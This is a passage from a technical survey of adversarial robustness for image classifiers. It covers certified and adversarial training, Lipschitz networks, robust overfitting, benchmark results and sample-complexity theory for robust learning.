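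If the training set contains the input (2, 1) with label +1 and the input (−2, −1) with label −1, the weights w = (2, 1) give both examples a margin of 5. The l_1 norm of w is 3, so an l_infinity attacker with radius 1.8 lowers the margin to 5 − 5.4 = −0.4 and changes both predictions. The l_2 norm of w is 2.24, so an l_2 attacker with radius 2.1 lowers the margin only to 5 − 4.7 = 0.3. The weights (1, 0) withstand the l_infinity attacker, with a margin of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, but not the l_2 attacker, who lowers the margin to 2 − 2.1 = −0.1.

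| Weights | Margin without attack | Worst margin, l_infinity radius 1.8 | Worst margin, l_2 radius 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

An l_infinity attacker can exploit every nonzero weight, so training against one favours weights concentrated on the most informative values. Training against an l_2 attacker favours weights in proportion to the difference between the classes. The weights (1, 0.2) would narrowly withstand both attackers, but a learner that maximises its worst margin relative to the size of its weights would not learn them by training against either set alone.

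The defender trains such a classifier by putting the lowered margin into an ordinary loss, such as log(1 + e^(−margin)). Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s this way. They noted that the method resembles the usual penalty on large weights, except that its effect fades for examples the model already classifies with confidence.

Changing the norm changes only q in the loss. Prediction uses w·x and needs neither p nor ε. To certify a prediction, the analyst divides |w·x| by ‖w‖_q to get the distance within which the prediction cannot change. For w = (2, 1) at the input (2, 1), that distance is 1.67 under l_infinity and 2.24 under l_2, whichever norm the defender used in training.

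### Certified training

Most of the networks below are ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the function max(0, z), applied to each value separately. Finding their exact worst-case loss is NP-hard. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the two usual substitutes. An attack finds one bad perturbation, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, which it computes from a description of the whole perturbation set.

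The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) studied in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For an l_infinity ball, it works as follows:

1. The program replaces each input value x_i with the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, it takes the midpoints c and half-widths r of the incoming intervals. The outgoing intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
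3. At each max(0, z), it applies the function to both ends of the interval.
4. At the last layer, it subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the right class. It puts these differences into the usual training loss in place of the actual ones.

Suppose the right class scores between 2 and 3 and the only other class scores between 0.5 and 1.5. The right class leads by at least 0.5, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.47. At the midpoints, the lead would be 1.5 and the loss 0.20. Since the smallest possible lead is positive, the same calculation certifies the example.

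The intervals are often too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, one unit computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second. The output always equals x, so it is positive. But interval arithmetic subtracts the range 0.5 to 1.5 from the range 1 to 3, which gives −0.5 to 2.5. If a positive output means the right label, the network is robust but the intervals can't prove it. Training on the interval loss therefore pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, which limits what it can learn.

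Convex relaxations give tighter bounds. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) lets the output of each unit whose input z could be negative or positive lie anywhere in the triangle between max(0, z) and the straight line joining the ends of that curve. This turns the worst case into a linear programme, whose value the paper bounds with a backward pass through the network. The perturbation set enters at the end of this pass as ε times a dual norm, as it does for a linear classifier. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses a semidefinite programme for networks with one hidden layer.

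On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Raghunathan and colleagues guaranteed a robust error of at most 35% for an l_infinity radius of 0.1. Wong and Kolter guaranteed at most 5.8% for the same radius, and the method of Melis and colleagues lowers this to 1.5%. However, the later progress did not come from tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter relaxations consistently works worse than training with plain intervals. One explanation they cite is that tight bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

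If the defender replaces the l_infinity ball with an l_2 ball, only the first-layer calculation in interval propagation changes. The half-width for a first-layer unit with weights w becomes ε‖w‖_2 instead of ε‖w‖_1. Rotations take more work because the defender has to derive the range of each pixel over all allowed angles. The resulting box includes many images that combine pixels from different angles, so the bound is loose. In either case, the defender has to retrain the network.

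### Mixing a bound with an attack

Recent certified training combines the upper bound with an attack. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, starts with a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. The student network has the same architecture and minimises

(1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher) + α × (interval loss).

The mismatch is between the teacher's class probabilities on the original image and the student's on an attacked one. This loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, but that doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier computes them after training. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Reducing α raised ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

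On CIFAR-10 with an l_infinity radius of 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.1% and an ordinary accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 56.0% and 67.5% for pure interval training. At 8/255 it barely improved certified accuracy, from 35.3% to 35.8%.

The teachers' results show why adversarial training alone isn't enough for certification. At 8/255, the teacher classified 42.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Melis and colleagues give its certified accuracy as about zero, based on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. This suggests a limit of the verifier more than a weakness of the network. The teacher's true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between about zero and 42.0%, whereas the student's must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%.

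### Lipschitz networks

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change anywhere, which avoids propagating a set around each input. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd. For a linear classifier, the smallest K is the dual norm of the weights. If a two-class network decides by the sign of its output f(x), its prediction cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K. With more classes, the analyst applies this bound to the difference between the top class's score and each other class's score, and takes the smallest distance.

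Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first input value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its l_2 length. The network's other operations, such as shifting parts of an image by one position and taking absolute values, never increase l_2 distances either. K is therefore 1 for the body of the network, and certification takes one pass and some simple arithmetic, whereas the smoothing certificates of Cohen and colleagues take about 100,000 passes.

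This design ties the network to one norm. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which has the same l_2 length but an l_infinity length of 1.41 instead of 1. Orthogonal layers therefore don't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 under l_infinity. A defender can convert the l_2 certificate, which divides the certified radius by √d, or build a different architecture, such as SortNet, which limits sensitivity under l_infinity. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is higher than AD-CERT's, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this radius.

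The radius is set in the training procedure, not in the architecture. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for l_2 radii of 0.14 and 1 because one set of training choices didn't suit both. They set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Their largest model for radius 0.14 has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. For radius 1, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. Smoothing reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 in 2019, so the certificate that takes less computation still comes with a large loss of accuracy.

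### Adversarial training

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the objective of adversarial training in the form that most later work uses:

minimise over the parameters θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of L(f_θ(z), y) ],

where L is the ordinary loss and f_θ is the network. An attack program approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training performs the outer minimisation. For l_p balls, the usual program is projected gradient descent:

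1. Start at a random point z in U(x).
2. Compute the gradient g, which describes how the loss changes with each input value at z.
3. Replace z with Π(z + a·s(g)). Here s(g) is the step direction, a is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point in U(x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train the network on z with the original label y.

The norm appears in both s and Π. The best direction is the one that raises the loss fastest for a step of length 1, measured in that norm. For l_infinity, this is the sign of each value in g. For l_2, it is g divided by its length, and for l_1, it is a change to the single value with the largest gradient. The projection clips each value separately for l_infinity but shrinks the whole perturbation for l_2. The table shows an example of a step and a projection with two input values.

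| Norm | Step direction when g = (2, 1) | Perturbation (0.05, −0.02) after projection to radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (1, 1) | (0.03, −0.02) |
| l_2 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.028, −0.011) |
| l_1 | (1, 0) | (0.03, 0) |

If the network were linear, a step of size *a* would raise the loss by *a* times the dual norm of the gradient *g*. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the same linear approximation in an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient's dual norm and start with a ball of that radius.

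The defender can change the set by replacing only the attack program, and the new set doesn't need to be a ball or suit gradient-based search. For rotations, the program can try many angles and return the image with the highest loss. The program only has to find bad cases, which is much easier than describing all cases tightly enough for a proof.

Writing a good attack can still be difficult. Scionis and colleagues adapted an existing attack to l_2 and l_infinity with the same few changes, but for l_1 they kept a separate step direction, projection and rule for adjusting the step size. Their l_1 step changes a limited number of values at once, and their projection must keep the input within both the l_1 ball and the valid pixel range.

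The attack also accounts for most of the computation in training. Madry and colleagues used seven steps for each CIFAR-10 image, so training took about eight times as many passes as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with a single step of size ε, which reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. One-step training takes much less computation, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still withstanding the one-step attack.

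Catastrophic overfitting persists in current fast methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a fast method for training a small network on CIFAR-10 collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Only a multi-step method that needs several times as much compute did better in the comparison.

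Adversarial training provides no certificate, and a verifier may fail to produce one afterwards, as it did for the AD-CERT teacher. Success on the training set also does not guarantee success on new examples. Montasser and colleagues point out that no theorem shows that adversarial training generalises to future perturbations from U, or even to those from the same attack program.

### Robust overfitting

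Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much less robust adversarially trained networks are on test images than on training images in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood the attack on nearly all training images but on fewer than half of the test images. On MNIST, the gap was small.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tracked the gap between robust error on training and test images during training. Robust test error reached its lowest point shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose, even though robust training error kept falling. This is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects training with multi-step attacks. Rice and colleagues found that stopping when robust test error was lowest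 improved robustness as much as almost all recent refinements of adversarial training.

Current figures on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, fit this account. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy is 53.4% for the network of Rice and colleagues, 53.1% for TRADES (a prominent refinement from 2019), and 44.0% for the network of Madry and colleagues. But Rice and colleagues used a network twice as wide as the other two, so early stopping may not explain all of the difference.

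Lipschitz networks also overfit in this way, so the attack program can't be the only cause. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters, ordinary accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

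Extra images have helped adversarial training. The leading network on RobustBench used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains, and has a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The best entry without additional images, real or synthetic, has 58.1%. The leading network is also much larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

### Accuracy against a single known set

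The table gives recent results from RobustBench, Melis and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound.

| Network | Dataset and perturbation set | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading RobustBench entry | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | Attacks |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | Proof |
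| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | Proof |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Proof |
| LipNeXt with synthetic images | CIFAR-10, l_2 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet, l_2 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |

At 8/255, the leading adversarially trained network is 38 percentage points ahead of AD-CERT. Loose verification explains very little of this gap, because AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.9 points higher than its certified accuracy. Requiring the network to be easy to verify explains somewhat more, since the AD-CERT teacher, which has the same seven-layer architecture, is 5 points better under AutoAttack and 20 points better without an attack. The remaining 32 points separate this teacher from the leading network, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. Certified training of ReLU networks has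 also improved slowly. RobustBench lists a 2020 network with 32.2% certified accuracy at this radius.

At 2/255, AD-CERT is still behind the 68.2% that Salman and colleagues certified with smoothing in 2019, although its certificates, unlike theirs, are deterministic.

Better attacks have lowered some of the figures on RobustBench. MeanSparse, a modification of an adversarially trained network, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first in the CIFAR-10 table. RobustBench now lists MeanSparse's best known robust accuracy as 73.1%, because an attack adapted to the modification caused more errors.

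Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this loss by comparing RobustBench networks with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the 98 networks that defend against l_infinity perturbations up to 8/255 have a mean robust accuracy of 53.4% and lose an average of 7.6 points on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the 30 networks for l_infinity perturbations up to 4/255 have a mean robust accuracy of 46.7% and lose 8.5 points. The loss is only 3.5 points for the 20 CIFAR-10 networks that defend against l_2 perturbations up to 0.5, which Bunzel considers a weaker threat.

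All these figures depend on the radius as well as the norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l_infinity radius on ImageNet, each of the ten networks they tested moved at least two places in the ranking.

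## How many examples are needed when the set is known

Adversarially trained networks often withstand an attack on nearly all of their training images but on far fewer test images. Learning theorists study how many training examples would close this gap for a learner that knows the perturbation set U exactly. A bound gives a number of examples, depending on ε and δ, that is enough for the learner's robust error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the examples come from. In the agnostic setting, the robust error only has to be within ε of the lowest robust error in the class.

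In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension d of the hypothesis class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever the perturbation set. They also showed that the learner must sometimes be improper, meaning that it outputs a predictor outside the class. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d, but two papers in 2026 reduced it to the same order as in ordinary learning.

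### A class on which every proper learner fails

The smallest version of the counterexample has three inputs, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. The class contains three classifiers, one for each input. Each classifier labels everything +1 except for a single perturbation of its input. Suppose that only two of the three inputs ever occur, each half of the time, and that the learner gets one training example. It can rule out the classifier that mislabels a perturbation of that example, but it can't tell which of the other two inputs also occurs. If it guesses wrong, its robust error is 1/2, so its average robust error is 1/4.

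More examples don't help if the class grows with them. For a learner with m examples, Montasser and colleagues use 3m inputs and give each classifier weak spots near exactly m of them. Only 2m of the inputs occur, and one classifier has all its weak spots near the other m. The learner has seen at most m inputs, so at least 2m are unseen, and at least half of those occur. Whichever classifier a proper learner picks, about half or more of its m weak spots will be near inputs that occur, so the expected robust error is again at least 1/4 for some choice of the 2m inputs. Combining these classes for every m gives a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

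The VC dimension of this class is still 1. No two classifiers share a weak spot, so two weak spots of the same classifier always get the same label, and weak spots of different classifiers never both get −1. The class cannot produce all four pairs of labels in either case.

An improper learner can succeed on the example by outputting a majority vote of any three different classifiers for the same 3m inputs, which isn't in the class. At most one of the three is wrong at any point, so the vote labels every perturbation of those inputs +1 and has zero robust error.

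The example depends on each input having a number of perturbations that grows exponentially with m. If each input has at most k perturbations, a single robust empirical risk minimiser needs only about d log(k)/ε examples, ignoring smaller factors, according to an earlier result that Montasser cites. This bound can still be large for images. On CIFAR-10 with an l_infinity radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so log k can be about 8,700. The 2019 paper left open whether particular classes of neural networks also need improper learners.

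### Majority votes and the dual VC dimension

The improper learner of 2019 runs a robust empirical risk minimiser on many small subsets of the training sample and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which adds them one at a time and gives more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Boosting continues until the majority vote is right on every perturbation of every training example. The learner then reduces the vote to a few classifiers, each of which depends on only a few training examples. A vote that depends on few examples but is right on the whole training sample is unlikely to make many errors on new examples.

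The minimum number of classifiers in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension, d\*. The ordinary VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of votes occurs at some input. Two partly overlapping intervals on a line produce all four combinations, since an input can be in both, in neither, or in either one alone. Three intervals can't produce all eight, because their six endpoints divide the line into at most seven pieces. The dual VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, the same as their VC dimension.

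The 2019 bound is of order d·d\*/ε, ignoring logarithms. For linear classifiers, d\* is about as large as d, so the bound is roughly quadratic in d. But d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. When d = 10, d\* can therefore reach 2,047, which makes d·d\* about 20,000. The corresponding factor in the bound for ordinary learning is d, which is 10.

The amount of computation was much worse. The learner makes on the order of n^d calls to the minimiser for n examples. With 1,000 examples and d = 10, that is 10^30 calls, and boosting adds further computation.

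### Binomial bagging

Bagging is an old method that trains the same learner on many random subsamples and takes a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version they call binomial bagging, which includes each training example in a subsample with probability 1/2. In its exact form, for m examples, it works as follows:

1. The learner forms all 2^m subsets of the training sample, including the empty one.
2. For each subset A, it runs a robust empirical risk minimiser, which returns a classifier h_A from the class.
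3. For an input z, it computes the share of these 2^m classifiers that return 1.
4. It returns 1 if this share is at least one half, and 0 otherwise.

In the realizable setting, each h_A is right on every allowed perturbation of every example in A, but may be wrong on perturbations of examples outside A. The proof that the vote generalises uses only this difference and the VC dimension.

The proof starts with a leave-one-out test, which removes one example, runs binomial bagging on the rest, and checks whether the attacker can fool the resulting predictor on the removed example. The test is repeated for each of the m examples, and q is the number of times the attacker succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

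For each failure i, let z_i be one perturbation of the removed input that the vote gets wrong. We then count errors on these q perturbations in two ways.

Half of the 2^m subsets omit example i. The vote that failed on z_i was taken over the classifiers from exactly these subsets, so at least half of those classifiers are wrong on z_i. At least a quarter of all the classifiers are therefore wrong on each z_i, and an average classifier makes at least q/4 errors on the q perturbations. No classifier can make more than q errors, so if fewer than 1/16 of them made q/5 or more, the average would be below q/4. Hence at least 1/16 of the classifiers make at least q/5 errors.

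**Few patterns of errors are possible.** When q is at least d, a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718, which is far fewer than 2^q for large q. Each way of labelling the points z_i gives one pattern of errors. Therefore, at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets must produce the same pattern, one with at least q/5 errors.

**A pattern with many errors is rare.** If h_A is wrong on z_i, then A can't contain example i. All subsets that produce a given pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. A random subset omits any particular q/5 examples with probability 2^(−q/5), so at most that fraction of subsets produce the pattern.

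Together, these steps give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. For any d, the inequality fails whenever q is at least 60d.

This proof barely depends on the perturbation set because the perturbations z_i are fixed. Each U(x) may be infinite, but the proof only requires counting labels at q points. The points can't be fixed in advance when analysing a single minimiser, because the attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing that classifier. In the counterexample, each classifier has its own weak spots, but to fool the vote, one perturbation has to fool about half of the classifiers at once.

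The leave-one-out bound applies to new examples because the removed example is equivalent to a fresh draw from the same distribution. After training on m examples, the expected robust error is therefore at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 10, this guarantees an expected robust error of at most 1% after about 60,000 examples.

An expectation doesn't rule out an occasional bad sample. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri run binomial bagging on the first t examples, for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, and take a majority vote over the results. The number of examples needed is then of order

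(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

No learner can improve on this order for every perturbation set, because U(x) = {x} is allowed and reduces the problem to ordinary learning, which has matching lower bounds.

In the agnostic setting, the classifiers can be wrong even on examples in their own subsets, and a cutoff of one half is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri average the vote shares from different values of t and choose the cutoff on a separate part of the sample. Their method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again the same as in ordinary learning. If the best classifier in the class has low robust error, their bound improves towards the realizable one.

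### The two papers of 2026

Montasser published the realizable bound slightly earlier, in August 2026, and Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the two papers as independent. His learner also takes a majority vote over robust empirical risk minimisers, but draws its subsamples differently. For each vote, it picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t. Montasser's proof is also different and uses, for each new example, the perturbation that a minimiser trained on a random sample is most likely to get wrong. It bounds the square of that probability, averaged over new examples.

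| Learner | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | Calls to the minimiser, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, Montasser and colleagues | d·d\*/ε, times logarithms | d·d\*/ε², times logarithms | about n^d |
| Bootstrap bagging, Montasser | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d/ε², times logarithms | d\* + log(1/δ) |
| Binomial bagging, Hanneke and Shaeiri | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 2^t for each t; with random subsets, d\* + log(m/δ) for each t |

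The entries leave out constant factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri have the better agnostic bound, but Montasser's learner makes fewer calls, and he proves that no learner can make far fewer in general. For every d, he constructs classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d\* calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples it has.

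The reason is that, in Montasser's classes, any group of fewer than d\* returned classifiers fails to distinguish some pair of inputs. Each classifier in the group gives both inputs the same label, although their correct labels are opposite. The learner can't separate these inputs however it combines the votes, and it is unlikely to be able to tell from the training sample which is which. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three minimisers is enough for the optimal rate. Robustness to a known set therefore requires no extra examples in the worst case, but it can require exponentially more training runs.

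Both papers compare only the worst distribution for robust learning with the worst distribution for ordinary learning, so robust learning can still need many more examples on a particular distribution. Schmidt and colleagues gave such a case in 2018, with two classes drawn from bell-shaped clouds of points. A constant number of examples was enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grew roughly with the square root of the number of input values. The two papers' theorems are consistent with this result, and they don't show that the amount of data ordinary training needs would close the gap on CIFAR-10.

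Montasser's bound also replaces several earlier ones that relied on extra assumptions. In tolerant learning, for example, the attacker can move an input anywhere within a ball of radius r, but the learner only has to match the best classifier for a slightly larger ball. The best previous bound for this easier task grew with the number of input values, whereas Montasser's does not and needs no tolerance. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a proof that, even with tolerance, proper learners can still fail on classes of VC dimension 1.

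Hanneke and Shaeiri draw two further implications from binomial bagging. When U(x) = {x}, their argument gives a short proof of the optimal bounds for ordinary learning. The second implication concerns proper learners and depends on how well a single member of the class can match a majority vote, which is measured by the projection number k. This is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any group of classifiers, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them differ from it. For thresholds, k is 2, because the middle threshold matches the majority everywhere. For intervals, k is 3, because a majority vote of intervals can have a gap, which a single interval cannot. For the class on which every proper learner fails, k is infinite.

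When k is finite, a proper learner can replace the vote with such a member of the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that this learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples for both ordinary and robust learning. Neither implication covers learners that can only call an attack program. However, Montasser states a consequence for learners with a perfect attack oracle, an idealised attack program that always finds a misclassified perturbation if one exists.

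### Predictors that look up the originals

Once trained, a majority vote is a fixed function. It classifies an input z by running each of its classifiers on z and counting the labels, which requires no information about which perturbations were allowed. Even in training, the learner needs U(x) only for the inputs in its sample.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) call learners with this limited knowledge "local" in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. They count the boosting learner of 2019 and adversarial training as local, and prove that local learners can fail where a learner with full knowledge of U succeeds. Their example consists of many pairs of inputs. In each pair, one input is labelled +1 and the other −1, with a third point between them. A coin toss for each pair decides which of the two inputs the attacker can move to the middle point. Every classifier in the class labels the pairs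 correctly, but classifiers in the class can label the middle points in any way.

A local learner knows the result of the coin toss only for pairs in its training sample. It has to guess the others, and its expected robust error is at least 1/6. A learner that knows U everywhere looks up which original could have produced each middle point and needs no training examples.

This doesn't conflict with the bounds for majority votes, since the class in the example has infinite VC dimension. It also doesn't prove that a predictor has to consult U when the test input arrives, because the learner could look up every middle point in advance and store the labels in a fixed function. A local learner lacks information about U away from its training examples. Whether a better-informed learner uses that information before or during testing is a separate question about computation.

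The general learner that Montasser and colleagues propose looks up its predictions in what they call a global one-inclusion graph. Each vertex is a possible data set of n examples that some classifier in the class labels with zero robust error. An edge joins two data sets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. In these cases, an attacker could make it impossible for the learner to tell which data set is the true one. The learner therefore gives each edge a direction, which determines in advance which of the two data sets it will treat as true. It chooses the directions to keep the average leave-one-out robust error low.

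To classify z after seeing n − 1 examples, the learner pairs each original x that could have produced z with each label. It keeps the pairs that form a vertex together with the training examples, and uses the directions of the edges to choose between pairs with opposite labels. The graph has to include all possible data sets because a graph built around z could change if the attacker chose a different perturbation of the same x, and the prediction might then change too.

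This learner is close to optimal for every class and every perturbation set. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust error is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n. It also works on some problems where an infinite VC dimension wrongly suggests that learning is impossible. For instance, suppose the inputs have infinitely many features, the class contains all linear classifiers through the origin, and the attacker can change every feature except ten known ones. The VC dimension is infinite, but the learner can ignore the features that the attacker controls and learn from the other ten. The number of examples it needs is proportional to the number of features the attacker cannot change.

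The graph also gives a dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible for a given class and set. Montasser's 2026 result shows that this dimension is at most a constant times d, as he and his colleagues had conjectured. A full description of U can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed on particular problems, but a learner given U only at its training examples already achieves the best bound that depends on d alone.

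Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, uses a similar lookup when no fixed distribution generates the examples. In each round, an adversary shows the learner a perturbed input z. The learner predicts a label, and the adversary then reveals an original x that could have produced z, with its label. With U known, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps the classifiers that have been robustly correct on every original revealed so far.
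2. For each label y, it lists the originals x for which z is in U(x) and at least one remaining classifier gives every perturbation of x the label y.
3. It compares each candidate for label 0 with each candidate for label 1, using a rule that it updates after mistakes.
4. If some candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts that candidate's label. Otherwise it predicts 1.

If some classifier in the class is robustly correct on every example, the number of mistakes is at most a version of the Littlestone dimension adapted to U, and Ashkezari proves that no learner can guarantee fewer. This dimension can be infinite even for a class as simple as thresholds on a line. The adversary can always choose z in the middle of the range of thresholds still possible, with a possible original on either side, and then reveal whichever original makes the prediction wrong. Thresholds have VC dimension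 1, so the bounds for majority votes rely on the examples coming from a fixed distribution.

For an l_p ball of radius r, the possible originals of an input z are the points within distance r of z, because distance is symmetric. Searching through them is hard, since a CIFAR-10 image can have up to 17^3072 originals at a radius of 8/255. None of these papers offers a practical way to search them for images.

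### Labelling a batch of test inputs

A learner can also wait for its test inputs before choosing a classifier. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021), the learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled, perturbed test inputs, and has to label only those test inputs. For each test input, it uses U to identify the possible originals, and it chooses a classifier that gives all of them the same label.

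Under this requirement, the learner is compared with the best classifier for a larger perturbation set. Suppose U(x) is a ball of radius r. The attacker can move x by r to reach z, but z could also have come from an original point a further r away. The chosen classifier must therefore be constant on points up to 2r from x, and the guarantee compares the learner with the best classifier for balls of radius 2r, not r.

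The difference matters when the classes are close together. In the earlier example on a line, where one class lies at or below 3 and the other at or above 5, the threshold 4 has zero robust error when r = 0.7. When r = 1.4, the perturbation sets of 3 and 5 overlap, so the realizable guarantee may no longer apply.

In 2021, it was reasonable to accept the larger set in exchange for a better bound, because the transductive bound grew linearly with d while the best bound for an ordinary learner could be exponential in d. The 2026 bounds are also linear in d, but they hold for the original radius and do not require a batch of test inputs, so the main statistical reason to accept the larger set no longer applies.

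### Computation and the size of real classes

All the bounds for majority votes assume that the learner can run a robust empirical risk minimiser exactly. Montasser shows that, given an efficient minimiser, the rest of his realizable learner adds little computation per call, and the calls can run in parallel. But for a ReLU network, even finding the worst perturbation of one image is NP-hard, and the minimiser would also have to find the network with the fewest robust errors. The 2019 paper openly ignored computation, and the 2026 papers reduce the number of calls but don't make each call easier.

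The bounds are also too weak for current networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the expected robust error bound of 60d/(m + 1) is below 100% only if the VC dimension d is at most 833, even for a task with two labels. A network with millions of parameters usually has a far larger VC dimension. The bounds describe how the number of examples needed grows, but they can't show that a particular network has learned enough from its sample.

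Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote over adversarially trained networks might reduce robust overfitting, but they report no experiments. Such a vote would multiply the computation needed for training and prediction by the number of networks. The realizable proof also depends on each classifier being right on every perturbation of every example it was trained on, which would not be guaranteed for these networks. If the attack program misses a perturbation of a training image, the network may misclassify that perturbation even though the image was in its training subset.

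## Learning from an attack program instead of a description of the set

The bounds for majority votes assume a robust empirical risk minimiser, which needs a description of the perturbation set U. Adversarial training needs only an attack program, but no theorem guarantees its robustness on new examples. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues looked for learners that have such a guarantee without needing a description of U. They considered three forms of access to an attacker.

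| Form of access | What the learner receives | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack oracle | For any classifier and labelled example it submits, a misclassified perturbation from U(x), or confirmation that there is none | Robust error, so every perturbation in U |
| Imperfect attacker | For any classifier and labelled example it submits, one attempted perturbation, which may fail even if a better attack would succeed | Future attacks by the same program |
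| Live attacker | Perturbed inputs to classify, each followed by its correct label | The total number of successful attacks |

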